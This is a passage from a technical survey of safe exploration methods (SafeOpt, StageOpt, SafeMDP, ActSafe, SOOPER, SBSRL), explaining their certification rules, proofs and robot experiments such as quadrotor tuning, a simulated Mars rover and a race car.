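This is the elimination rule restricted to certified points. The expanders are points that could enlarge the safe set if their value turned out to be as high as the band allows:

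G_t = {x in S_t : u_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for at least one x′ outside S_t}.

SafeOpt samples the point in M_t or G_t with the largest width w_t(x). G_t is defined optimistically, using the upper end of the band, while S_t is defined pessimistically. If the optimism turns out to be wrong, SafeOpt only wastes a sample, because every expander is already certified safe.

In the example, the bands at the three sampled points might look like this when the safe set ends at 0.75:

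| Point | Band | Width | Possible maximizer? | Could certify out to |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | yes | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 to 0.55 | 0.25 | yes | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 | no | 0.85 |

The points at 0.4 and 0.7 are expanders, because sampling them could certify points beyond 0.75. Of the three points, the agent would sample x = 0.4 again, where the band is widest. If the search stopped now, SafeOpt would recommend x = 0, the certified point with the highest lower bound.

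Without expanders, a safe search can get stuck. Sui and colleagues tested this by comparing SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, a heuristic that applies the GP-UCB rule within the safe set. They drew 100 random fields from a Gaussian process on a 50-by-50 grid, chose 100 random safe starting points in each, and ran both algorithms for 100 steps from every start. SafeOpt found better points on average. In some runs, the points at the edge of Safe-UCB's safe set were only just above the threshold, too low to be chosen by a rule that selects for high values. Both algorithms very rarely sampled below the threshold, while ordinary GP-UCB, which has no safe set, did so repeatedly.

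These fields matched the model exactly, so Sui and colleagues also ran tests on recorded real-world data. In one test, the agent recommended films that a user had already rated, and a film counted as unsafe if its rating was below the average of all ratings. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top mark, SafeOpt began with *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all above the threshold. GP-UCB's fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was below it. The other test used muscle responses to 351 electrical stimulations of the spinal cord in injured rats, with similar results. SafeOpt occasionally made unsafe recommendations in the film data, where people's tastes are not guaranteed to satisfy a norm bound or a Lipschitz condition.

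### Why every sample is safe

The safety proof is short. Suppose that the band contains the field at all points and all steps, which has a probability of at least 1 − δ. The rest is induction:

1. Every point in S_0 is safe by assumption.
2. Suppose that every point in S_{t−1} is safe, and take any point x′ in S_t. By the definition of S_t, some x in S_{t−1} satisfies l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Because the band contains the field, f(x) ≥ l_t(x). Because of the Lipschitz constant, f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′).
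4. Together, these inequalities give f(x′) ≥ h, so x′ is safe.

The risk doesn't add up along a chain of certificates. A point fifty links from the seed is as well protected as the seed's immediate neighbour, because both depend on the band holding everywhere. But if the band is wrong at a single point, the agent may certify an unsafe point next to it and continue expanding from there.

The proof uses four things the agent cannot check before it starts: the safety of the seed, the Lipschitz constant L, and the norm bound and noise scale used to set β_t. Because a wrong norm bound makes the band unreliable, Fiedler and colleagues proposed LoSBO, a variant that certifies points using only L and a limit on the noise.

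### What the agent can and cannot reach

Suppose the true field in the example is 0.5 at x = 0 and falls to 0.4 at x = 0.4. It then falls with slope −1, crossing zero at x = 0.8 and reaching −0.2 at x = 1. From there it rises with slope 1, becomes safe again at x = 1.2 and peaks at 0.9 at x = 2.1. This field satisfies L = 1 and agrees with all the bands above.

The agent will never sample the peak. To get past the gap, it would need a certified point x on the near side with l_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some x′ on the far side. But an unsafe point z lies between them. Since f(z) < 0, the value at x is less than L · d(x, z), which is less than L · d(x, x′), so the certificate would fail even if f(x) were known exactly. Neither more samples nor a smaller valid L can change this. In two or more dimensions, the agent may be able to go around an unsafe region if there is a safe route with enough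 margin.

Sui and colleagues therefore measure success against what a careful agent could reach. If it knew the field in a set S with an error of at most ε, it could certify

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x′ : f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in S}.

Applying this operation to the seed repeatedly until the set stops changing gives the reachable set R̄_ε(S_0). The highest value in it, written f*_ε, is the safely reachable optimum. With ε = 0.05, the reachable set in the example ends at x = 0.75. The safely reachable optimum is 0.5, at the starting point, because the peak of 0.9 lies outside the set.

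The convergence theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sample is safe and, from step t* onwards, the recommended point has a value of at least f*_ε − ε. In the convention used here for β_t, t* is the smallest t for which

t / (β_t² γ_t) ≥ C_1 (|R̄_0(S_0)| + 1) / ε²,

where C_1 = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ) and |R̄_0(S_0)| is the number of points that the agent could reach with perfect knowledge of the field.

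The proof relies on information gain. As long as the safe set doesn't grow, M_t and G_t can only lose points, and the agent always samples the widest band in them. After n such samples, the widest band is at most √(C_1 β_t² γ_t / n). Once this is below ε, the agent either certifies a new point or has already certified everything in R̄_ε(S_0). Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the safe set always stays inside R̄_0(S_0), so it cannot grow more often than there are reachable points, which limits the total number of samples.

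The theorem shows that the search eventually succeeds, but t* is far too large to help plan an experiment. With the earlier values of λ = 0.01, B = 2 and δ = 0.01, an accuracy of ε = 0.1 and only 100 reachable points, t* would be more than a million even if β_t and γ_t stayed at 5.7 and 2.3, their values after one reading. The bound is this large because it covers the worst case, in which the safe set grows by one point at a time and the agent has to learn almost from scratch each time.

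The safely reachable optimum excludes both regions behind a gap and points that are safe by too small a margin. The seed also needs a margin, because a starting point exactly at the threshold cannot certify any neighbour as safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2015) therefore sets the threshold slightly below the initial controller's score.

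A Lipschitz constant set too high can also shrink the reachable set. On a continuous line it would only shorten the steps, but on a grid each step has to reach at least the next point. With a spacing of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the agent in the example can reach x = 0.7 if L = 1 but only x = 0.5 if L = 3. If L = 5, it never leaves the starting point. The theorem would still hold, because the safely reachable optimum would be the value at the starting point.

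### Certifying without a Lipschitz constant

The band already covers points that the agent has not sampled, so it can certify them directly:

S_t = S_0 ∪ {x : l_t(x) ≥ h}.

Sui and colleagues suggested this as an addition to the Lipschitz test. If a point only has to pass one of the two tests, a version of the convergence theorem still holds, with the number of reachable points replaced by the total number of candidates. Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz test completely. Safety then follows directly from the band, without induction, but they could no longer prove that the agent explores everything it can reach.

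The two tests can certify different points. In the earlier example with a single reading at x = 0, the norm bound and the length scale imply L = 2. With the valid scaling factor of 5.7, the Lipschitz test certifies points out to 0.21, the lower edge at x = 0 divided by L, while the band certifies them only out to 0.14. With β = 2, the Lipschitz test reaches 0.40 and the band 0.46. Near an isolated sample, the lower edge of a valid band drops faster than the field can, because its slope depends on β_t rather than B, and a valid β_t is larger than B. The band does better where several samples surround a point, because it combines their readings, while the Lipschitz test uses one certified point at a time. With a kernel that encodes a repeating pattern, the band could also certify points on the far side of an unsafe gap.

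Without L, the expanders also need a new definition. Berkenkamp and colleagues add an imaginary noiseless reading at a certified point x, equal to the upper edge of the band there, and recompute the posterior. If this certifies any new point, x is an expander. Testing every certified point this way would be slow, so they first find the possible maximizer with the widest band. Only points with a wider band could be chosen ahead of it, so the algorithm tests just those, from widest to narrowest, and stops at the first expander.

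In SafeOpt-MC, the 2016 version with several safety functions, a point needs a certificate for each function, and the certificates may come from different neighbours. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat the reward and all safety functions as one larger function with an extra input that selects among them. A single band then covers all the functions with a total failure probability of δ. The agent samples the possible maximizer or expander with the largest uncertainty in any one function.

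### The quadrotor experiments

The 30 flights with the two-gain controller were the first test of SafeOpt on a real robot. Berkenkamp and colleagues divided the range of gains into 10,000 combinations and used only the confidence band, with β = 2, to decide which were safe. The first three flights were close together, because the algorithm had to learn how quickly performance changed around the starting point. It then took larger steps to expand the safe set and finally sampled more densely around the best gains. An ordinary search would have begun with gains of (0.1, 0.1), where the model was most uncertain, and the drone would have become unstable.

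Berkenkamp and colleagues then used a more sophisticated controller. Its two parameters were a time constant, which sets how quickly the drone reacts, and a damping ratio. The reward was now the average error in following the commanded position. When they again defined safety as a minimum reward, the algorithm moved towards ever faster reactions, which amplified the noise in the measurements. They aborted the run after a serious crash.

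The certificates may have been correct in this run, because the proof protects only the quantity that the user declares as the safety measure. The researchers added a separate safety function that limited the drone's rotation rate to 0.5 radians per second. The algorithm then expanded the safe set towards higher damping instead and stopped before breaking the limit. The limit left little margin, because the drone could hardly perform the manoeuvre at less than 0.4 radians per second.

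| Task | Safety rule | Flights | Unsafe flights |
|--|--|--|--|
| Move 1 m, two gains | Score not much worse than at the start | 30 | None |
| Move 1 m, new controller | Minimum reward only | Not reported | Serious crash, run aborted |
| Move 1 m, new controller | Minimum reward and rotation limit | Not reported | None |
| Circle at 1 m/s | Average error at most 0.2 m and rotation limit | Not reported | None |
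| Circle at up to 1.8 m/s | Same as for the slower circle | Not reported | None reported |

For the faster circles, the experimenters added flying speed to the model as a context, an input that affects performance but isn't chosen by the agent in the usual way. Data from flights at 1 m/s informed the model's predictions at slightly higher speeds. The experimenters raised the speed to the highest value with at least one certified controller, let the algorithm learn there, and repeated this up to 1.8 m/s. The best controllers at high speed reacted more slowly than those at low speed. The theory requires a non-empty safe set for every context that comes up, which holds when the experimenter raises the speed carefully but not when an adversary picks the contexts. According to Stenger and colleagues, others have since combined contexts and safe sets on hardware, including a rotational motion system.

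The first experiment had no violations in 30 flights, but even if the flights had been independent trials, that result would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 10% per flight, at 95% confidence. They were not independent, because the algorithm chose each flight based on the earlier ones. The formal guarantee also did not apply with β = 2, though the cautious length scale probably made up for some of this.

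Stenger and colleagues credit this work with introducing safe Bayesian optimization to control and robotics, but most of the 110 studies in their 2026 review that tuned controllers on real hardware used ordinary Bayesian optimization on problems with few parameters. SafeOpt has particular trouble with many parameters because it has to check a grid. With a hundred values per gain, two gains make 10,000 candidates and six make a trillion. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that a suitable prior is hard to specify in many dimensions.

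### Learning about safety first, or only when necessary

SafeOpt-MC compares uncertainty about reward with uncertainty about safety, which makes little sense if one is a temperature and the other a gripping force. If the reward varies ten times as much as the safety measure, its confidence bands will usually be the widest and will determine almost every choice. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the functions. StageOpt, introduced in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018), avoids the comparison by sampling only expanders until the safe set stops growing, then searching the safe set for the highest reward, for instance with GP-UCB. Its certificates and proof of safety are the same as SafeOpt's.

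The first stage has a sample bound like SafeOpt's, which depends on the number of reachable points. The second has the usual kind of bound for GP-UCB, which doesn't depend on that number. The two stages can also use different measurements. For example, a doctor could first ask a patient only whether a treatment is comfortable and measure its benefit later.

In simulations on a 25-by-25 grid, Sui and colleagues gave the safety functions a tenth of the reward's amplitude. They ran 30 random combinations of functions from ten starting points each. StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good points sooner. They also tested a constrained method that limits the risk of each sample separately. To keep the total risk over 100 samples below 10%, it had to limit the risk per sample to 0.1%, which made it too cautious to find the best point.

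Sui and colleagues then used a version of StageOpt to choose spinal cord stimulation for a patient with paralysis in all four limbs. The implant had 32 electrodes and was meant to help the patient grip. Over ten weeks and 564 trials, the algorithm never sampled an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 its patterns worked better than the physicians' best choice. This is much more data than the drone flights provide, but it comes from one patient. Sui and colleagues also point out that their model assumes a patient's response doesn't change during treatment.

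With a separate first stage, the agent may use most of its samples to map safe regions that turn out to be useless. GoOSE instead expands the safe set only where the task requires it. It can be added to any search method that ignores safety. The search method proposes a point that could still turn out to be safe. If the point is already certified as safe, the agent samples it. If not, the agent samples certified points that could help certify the proposed one, until that point is either certified or ruled out. If it is ruled out, the search method proposes another.

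In the example on the line, suppose the safe set ends at 0.4 and the search method proposes x = 0.6. GoOSE would sample at 0.4 until the lower end of the band there reached 0.2, which is enough to certify 0.6. It would not check whether 0.75 is safe unless a later proposal required it. This saves few samples if the search method keeps proposing points in different directions, because the agent will then explore nearly everything anyway.

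ISE, short for information-theoretic safe exploration, replaces the expanders with a direct measure of how much a sample would reduce uncertainty about safety. For a certified point x and any other point z, it computes how much a reading at x would reduce the entropy of whether z is safe. It then samples the x that gives the largest reduction for any single z. A point that is safe with probability 50% has an entropy of one bit, while one that is safe with probability 99% has only 0.08 bits. A sample is therefore valuable if it could settle whether a doubtful point is safe. A wide band at a certified point doesn't make it worth sampling if the reading would only confirm the status of points that are already clear.

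This criterion needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a grid, so it is easier to use with continuous parameters. A later version adds a second criterion, based on how much a sample would reveal about the highest safe value. This version has a proof that the agent stays safe with high probability and learns this value to any desired precision. Certification still relies on the lower edge of the band, so choosing better samples cannot correct a band that is too narrow.

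### Keeping the regret low as well

SafeOpt's convergence theorem bounds the time the agent needs to find a good point but not the reward it loses on the way. Finding a good point and losing little reward conflict because the expanders are often close to the threshold, where rewards are low if the same field measures reward and safety. An agent that avoids these samples, like Safe-UCB, may never certify the best reachable point. It then loses a fixed amount of reward on every later sample, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of samples.

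Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, address this by exploring first. Their algorithm, SGP-UCB, takes random samples from the seed, uses them to estimate the safe set, and then applies the GP-UCB rule to points certified as safe. Under their assumptions, the regret grows more slowly than the number of samples. The reward and the safety measure are both random draws from Gaussian processes, so the guarantee is the kind that holds for a fleet of drones rather than for one particular drone.

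The random phase also requires a seed that is informative about the rest of the field. If the seed is a single controller and the best controller is several length scales away, no number of samples from the seed will show that the best controller is safe. SafeOpt would instead move towards it in small steps.

Losalka and Scarlett obtain regret bounds from a different assumption, that safety is monotone in one variable. Drug dose is a typical example, since a higher dose is never safer than a lower one. For each setting of the other variables, the safe doses form an interval from the lowest dose up to a single boundary, so an agent that raises the dose step by step cannot miss a separate safe region. Their algorithm can learn approximately where the whole boundary lies. It also needs no separate expanders, because the way to expand the safe set is always to raise the dose.

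Judging whether the assumption holds usually requires expert knowledge. It is plausible for the amplitude of an electrical stimulus but not for the choice of electrodes, which have no natural order from safe to dangerous. It would be wrong for the field on the line, which becomes unsafe at x = 0.8 and safe again at x = 1.2.

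## Safe exploration when actions move the agent between states

SafeOpt can sample any point certified as safe, regardless of where it sampled last. This suits tuning a drone, where an engineer can switch directly from one pair of gains to another. But a rover must drive to a hillside to measure its slope, and every place it crosses on the way must also be safe. The rover could also reach a place that is harmless in itself but has no safe way out.

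The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, a rule for which state follows each action, and a reward. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

### Certifying the way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to MDPs with a finite number of states. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, assumes that transitions between states are deterministic and known to the agent. Only the safety field f is unknown, and the agent can take noisy measurements of it only at its current state. The goal is to explore as much of the safe region as possible, and there is no reward.

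The algorithm keeps two sets. The larger one, S_t, contains the states that pass SafeOpt's Lipschitz test. The smaller one, Ŝ_t, contains the states that the agent may actually enter. To get into Ŝ_t, a state in S_t must pass two more tests:

- **Reach:** some action leads to it in one step from a state in Ŝ_{t−1}.
- **Return:** some sequence of actions leads from it back to Ŝ_{t−1}, passing only through states in S_t.

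The algorithm computes the return test backwards. It starts with Ŝ_{t−1}, adds every state in S_t from which one action leads into the set, and repeats this until there are no more states to add.

SafeMDP defines expanders as SafeOpt does, but only states in Ŝ_t qualify. The agent picks the expander with the widest band, finds the shortest safe route to it with Dijkstra's algorithm, goes there and takes a reading. It stops when there are no expanders left or when all their bands are narrower than a chosen accuracy ε. The agent must be able to travel between any two states in the safe seed without leaving it. A single state is enough if the agent can stay there.

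A grid of six squares shows what the return test does. The numbers are the true values of the field, which the rover doesn't know:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|--|--|--|--|
| Top | A: 0.9 | B: 0.8 | C: 0.4 |
| Bottom | D: 0.6 | P: 0.3 | U: −0.1 |

Suppose h = 0 and the field changes by at most 0.5 per step. The rover can drive both ways between neighbouring squares, except at P, which lies at the foot of a ledge. It can drop into P from B or D, but the only way out leads to U, the one unsafe square. The rover starts at A, and a few readings in a square determine the field there to within 0.05.

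1. At A, the lower end of the band is 0.85. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.35, so B and D are certified safe. The rover can reach both in one step and drive straight back, so both enter Ŝ_t.
2. The rover takes readings at B and D. The lower end at B is 0.75, which certifies C and P. C also passes the return test, because the rover can drive back to B. P fails it, because its only exit leads to U, which has no certificate.
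3. At C, the band runs from 0.35 to 0.45. Even the upper end is too low to certify U, and the other squares are too far from U to do so. SafeMDP stops with A, B, C and D.

The agent correctly classifies P as safe but never goes there. Without the return test, it might well have chosen P as its next target, and it would then have had to stay there forever or drive to U.

New readings can change whether P passes the return test. If C had a value of 0.6 and U a value of 0.2, the readings at C would certify U. P would then pass in the same step, because the rover could leave it through U and C.

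The theorem makes the same assumptions as SafeOpt's and also requires a connected seed. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent passes through is safe, including those on the way to a target. After a finite number of readings, Ŝ_t contains every state that an agent knowing the field to within ε could certify, reach and return from. It contains no state that an agent with perfect knowledge of the field would exclude. Turchetta and colleagues believed this was the first proof of complete exploration in an MDP with a safety constraint. The bound on the number of readings has the same form as SafeOpt's, but it only loosely limits how far the agent has to travel, because SafeMDP always goes to the most uncertain expander and may cross the whole explored region for a single reading.

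Moldovan and Abbeel proposed in 2012 that an exploring agent should only use policies from which it can recover, but their method had to solve a large optimization problem at every step. Turchetta and colleagues reduced the computation by splitting the problem in two. The Gaussian process determines which states are safe, and a search on the map determines which of those states the agent can leave again.

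### The rover on Mars

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using a digital terrain model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The area had a hill in one corner that the rover could not climb and a crater in another that it could not leave. The rover had the same limits as the Mars Science Laboratory, which can climb slopes of up to 30°. It moved one metre at a time, and the algorithm treated any climb steeper than 25° as unsafe.

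On Mars, the rover's safety depends on the move it makes rather than on where it is. SafeMDP handles this by adding an extra state for each action, which the agent passes through on its way to the next square. By this measure, driving down into the crater is safe, but driving back up is not. The rover had to infer from its height readings which moves it could reverse, whereas in the grid the ledge was marked on the map.

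In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area the rover could safely reach and attempted no unsafe moves. Three variants each omitted one part of the algorithm. Without the return test, the rover soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety threshold, it crossed the crater rim and eventually attempted an unsafe move. Without expanders, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

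The theorem does not cover this run because Turchetta and colleagues fixed the scaling factor at √2, or about 1.4 standard deviations, which is meant to keep each step safe rather than all steps together. Under the model, a move that only just passes this test has about an 8% chance of being steeper than 25°. The rover's real limit was five degrees higher, which partly offset this risk. The researchers also had to tune the kernel to make exploration both safe and reasonably fast, which would not be possible for unmapped terrain.

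### Moves that can go wrong

Because a real rover can skid, *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) replaces SafeMDP's fixed moves with random ones whose probabilities the agent knows. Suppose that, in the grid, driving from B to C has a 10% chance of sending the rover sliding into P. The paper's algorithm, S.S. Explorer, would not let the rover go to C, even though C is safe and the way back from it is clear, because it requires every possible outcome of a move to be a state from which the rover can return.

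The algorithm's return test also allows for slips on the way back. A state passes if some action has a chance of bringing the agent closer to the certified set and no chance of taking it to a state that fails the test. The algorithm removes the states that fail and retests the others until all of them pass. In a finite state space, an agent in any remaining state will return to the certified set with probability 1, though it may take arbitrarily long if it keeps slipping.

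For continuous spaces, Shinde and colleagues dropped the return test and kept only the test on arrival. The robot then stays safe from moment to moment, with high probability, but it can get stuck. They suggest lowering β_t step by step if the robot finds no new states to certify. That may get it moving again, but it adds states to the safe set without new evidence that they are safe.

One intended use is a robot arm that must push past bottles that look identical but differ in weight and friction, without tipping any too far. The safety model uses the arm's position relative to each bottle, so earlier readings remain useful after the bottle moves. With several bottles, the arm may only enter positions that are safe for all of them. As the bottles move, this set of positions can shrink and leave the arm without a safe way back.

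### When the agent has to learn the dynamics

For most robots, nobody knows exactly where an action leads. The next state is

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t) + noise,

where the function F, the dynamics, is unknown. The agent can fit a Gaussian process to each coordinate of F, with the state and action as inputs, and obtain a confidence band for the next state. The trouble is that it has to predict the state after that from a starting point which is itself uncertain.

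Suppose that each one-step prediction is off by up to 0.01 and that the dynamics can enlarge a difference between two states by 20% per step. After t steps, the prediction can be off by 0.01 · (1.2^t − 1)/0.2, which is 0.26 after ten steps, 1.9 after twenty and 11.8 after thirty. A model with small one-step errors can therefore be too inaccurate to predict whether a longer manoeuvre will hit a wall.

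Three recent algorithms therefore certify whole policies instead of individual states. They use a constrained MDP, in which every step has a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 for each collision. A policy counts as safe if its expected total cost stays within a budget d. This requirement is much weaker than SafeOpt's, because with a budget of 0.1, a policy that causes a collision in one episode out of ten still counts as safe.

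The algorithms also learn in episodes. At the end of each episode, someone puts the robot back at the start, so a dead end can harm only that episode. The reset serves the same purpose as SafeMDP's return test. Resetting is easy in a simulator but often hard with a real machine, and both 2026 papers describe learning without resets as an open problem.

### Pessimistic about cost, optimistic about learning

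*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeOpt's logic to policies. The algorithm starts with at least one policy that the user knows is safe. After each episode, it calculates a policy's expected cost under the worst dynamics that fit every confidence band so far. It then certifies another policy if this worst-case cost, plus the largest possible difference in cost between the two policies, is within the budget. The added term plays the same role as L · d(x, x′) in SafeOpt. It depends on how differently the two policies act and on the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the cost.

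At first, ActSafe ignores the reward and chooses the certified policy with the largest expected sum of posterior standard deviations along its trajectory. It calculates each policy's sum using the plausible dynamics that make that sum largest. If this assumption is too optimistic, the robot may learn less than expected, but the error does not make the policy less safe. The same is true of SafeOpt's expanders. After n* episodes, ActSafe switches to maximizing reward within the certified set.

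The theorem assumes that each coordinate of F has norm at most B under a known kernel, that the noise is normal, and that the agent knows the reward and cost functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode uses a policy within the budget. After the exploration phase, the final policy is within ε of the best one that a careful agent could have certified from the same start. As and colleagues believe that no earlier work had proved both safety and a bound on the number of episodes for learning continuous dynamics in this way.

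The required number of exploration episodes grows with the sixth power of their length T, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes. The guarantee covers only the final policy, so the robot may collect almost no reward while it explores.

The theorem's algorithm is impractical because it requires searching through all plausible dynamics. The version that As and colleagues tested instead checks each policy directly against the current confidence band and approximates the worst case. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that such approximations lose the guarantee, even when the model is a Gaussian process.

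### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

A safety filter, or shield, leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and checks its actions. If an action could take the robot out of a safe set of states, the filter replaces it with one that keeps the robot inside. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes several variants. Many use constraints written by hand, which tend to be too restrictive. Fisac and colleagues instead combined a Gaussian process model of the dynamics with reachability analysis, which calculates the states from which a controller can still avoid failure in the worst case. As new data reduce the model's uncertainty, this filter becomes less restrictive.

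Another variant switches control to a recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues used a neural network trained on previously collected data to determine when to switch. According to Yang and colleagues, the network's reliability depends heavily on how well those data cover the relevant situations, and such data are often scarce for dangerous tasks.

Filters are popular because they work with any learning algorithm, but As et al. point out that they can lead to arbitrarily bad exploration. If a policy keeps proposing forbidden actions, the filter keeps substituting the same safe ones, and the robot learns little from them.

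*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) addresses this by including the switch in the training. Its algorithm, SOOPER, requires a prior policy that is safe but usually performs poorly, which might come from a simulator or recorded data. At each step, the learned policy proposes an action, and SOOPER adds the cost of the episode so far to a pessimistic estimate of all further costs if the robot took this action and then followed the prior policy to the end. If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over.

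Suppose the budget is 1 and the robot has used 0.4. If the proposed action followed by the prior policy would use at most 0.5 more, the robot can take the action. If a later action followed by the prior policy would bring the total to 1.05, the robot switches to the prior policy while that policy can still finish the episode within the budget. A state is off limits here if recovering from it might use more than the remaining budget, whereas in SafeMDP a state was off limits if no safe route led back from it.

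SOOPER keeps the estimate pessimistic without searching for the worst dynamics. It predicts with the posterior mean and adds a penalty of λ times the posterior standard deviation to the cost of each step. The proof needs a very large λ. It is about 17,000 for a discount factor of 0.99 (which makes each later step count 1% less), four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, a maximum cost and prior variance of 1, and β = 5.7. A standard deviation of 0.001 then adds 17 to the cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. A robot that used this λ would hand over to the prior policy almost everywhere except in states it had sampled very well.

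The learned policy trains in a simulation based on the same model. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over, and the learned policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn. It therefore learns to avoid handing over control wherever it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to explore, so it doesn't need the separate exploration phase that ActSafe uses.

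This allowed Wendl and colleagues to also bound the reward lost during learning. If the Lipschitz constants and a norm bound are known, the noise is normal, and a safe prior policy is available, every episode stays within the budget with high probability. The total regret over N episodes grows at most as γ_N^(7/2) √N, apart from logarithmic factors, where γ_N is the information gain.

For the average loss to go to zero, the information gain must grow more slowly than N^(1/7), which it does with the squared exponential kernel. With a Matérn kernel, the growth rates from Vakili and colleagues imply that ν must be more than three times the number of state and action variables. A cart balancing a pole has four state variables and one action, so ν would have to exceed 15. In practice ν is usually 5/2 or less, so the regret bound is useful only for extremely smooth dynamics.

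### Checking a policy on sampled dynamics

SBSRL, the algorithm from *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, checks safety against a finite number of sampled dynamics instead of the worst case. Before learning starts, it draws M complete functions from the Gaussian process prior, each a possible version of the dynamics. After each episode, it clips these functions to stay within all the confidence bands so far. A policy may run on the robot only if its expected cost is at most d − Δ under all M functions.

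The argument for safety is that at least one of the functions is probably close to the truth. If a single draw is close enough with probability p, then at least one of M draws is close with probability at least 1 − δ as soon as

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For p = 5% and δ = 1%, 90 draws are enough. But for a whole function, p is tiny. The paper's lower bound on p is exp(−m(B²/2 + φ)), where m is the number of state variables and φ is positive and grows with the required closeness. With m = 4 and B = 2, this bound gives about 13,700 draws even if φ is left out, and 41 million if φ = 2. The paper calls this a conservative worst-case bound and reports that far fewer draws were enough in practice.

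The margin Δ covers the remaining difference between the closest draw and the true dynamics. If they differ by at most ζ in each coordinate, the margin is

Δ = ζ √m T² C_max / σ_n,

where C_max is the highest possible cost of a step and σ_n is the standard deviation of the noise. The margin grows only with the square of the episode length, although errors in a predicted trajectory can grow exponentially. This works because of the noise. If it is normal, shifting the predicted next state by ζ changes the probability of any outcome by less than ζ/σ_n. Most of the time, the robot might just as well have been following the other dynamics. The less noise there is, the worse the bound becomes.

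The margin is still impractically large. With four state variables, 50 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, a noise level of 0.1 and ζ = 0.01, it is 500, although an entire episode can cost at most 50. Reducing the margin to 1 would require ζ = 0.00002, which would increase φ and therefore the number of draws.

SBSRL maximizes the reward in every episode but requires the expected total posterior standard deviation along the trajectory to reach a minimum. If the most rewarding safe policy already visits enough unfamiliar states, this requirement has no effect. Once no safe policy can reach the minimum, the agent has learned what it can within the safe set, and the algorithm stops.

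The theorem requires the prior model to be accurate enough that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under all dynamics that are plausible at the start. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, every episode then stays within the budget, and the algorithm stops after a finite number of episodes with a policy within ε of the best reachable one. A policy is reachable if a continuous path of safe policies connects it to one that was safe from the start. Like SafeOpt, SBSRL is therefore not guaranteed to find safe policies that are separated from the initial ones by unsafe policies.

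### Proofs for Gaussian processes, robots with neural networks

The experiments with Gaussian processes are small. For ActSafe and SBSRL, they consist of two standard simulations in which the agent has to swing a pendulum or a pole on a cart upright. On larger tasks, all three algorithms used ensembles of neural networks instead.

| Algorithm and task | Model | Cost during learning | Reward |
|--|--|--|--|
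| ActSafe, pendulum and cart | GP | None in ten episodes | Lower than for two unsafe variants |
| ActSafe, navigation from images | Ensemble | Much lower than for three competitors | Slightly below the best competitor |
| SOOPER, five simulated tasks | Ensemble | Within budget on all five | At least equal to competitors that kept to the budget |
| SOOPER, real race car | Ensemble | Within budget | About twice that of the prior policy |
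| SBSRL, pendulum and cart | GP | Within budget in every episode | Close to the optimum |
| SBSRL, real race car | Ensemble | Within budget | Higher than that of the prior policy |

The GP experiments show that uncertainty matters for safety. When As and colleagues replaced the pessimistic cost with the cost under the posterior mean, the robot incurred costs in both simulations. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (SBSRL) reports that the same change led to violations in both. On the pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy faster than two versions of ActSafe that only explored for their first three or five episodes.

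For the image tasks, As and colleagues let the agent collect 200,000 steps of data, less than 5% of the total, before counting violations, because networks with random initial weights cannot predict danger. They compare this warm-up to a supervised phase in a controlled environment. But the theorem assumes that safe policies are available from the start, whereas here the agent learned what was dangerous in a phase where nothing penalized unsafe behaviour. In harder versions of these tasks, with rare rewards, ActSafe exceeded the budget once after the warm-up.

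The most demanding test is a small remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second and has to reach a goal behind a row of tyres, with delays in its steering and position measurements. Wendl and colleagues took their prior policy from a physics simulator and repeated the training five times. SBSRL started from recorded drives of the real car, with three repetitions. Its cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, so the car could touch a tyre and stay within the budget. Costs were higher when SBSRL used the ensemble's average prediction instead of checking every network.

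These results are encouraging, but the theorems give them little support. SOOPER's proof assumes that the true dynamics always lie inside a band of known width, which nobody has proved for an ensemble. SBSRL's bound depends on the number of independent draws from a prior, but its networks all train on the same data and may share a mistake that adding more networks would not fix. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that the disagreement in an ensemble can almost vanish in gaps between the data, where a warning matters most. The evidence for safety on hardware therefore comes from eight training runs on one kind of car.

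### How far safe exploration can go

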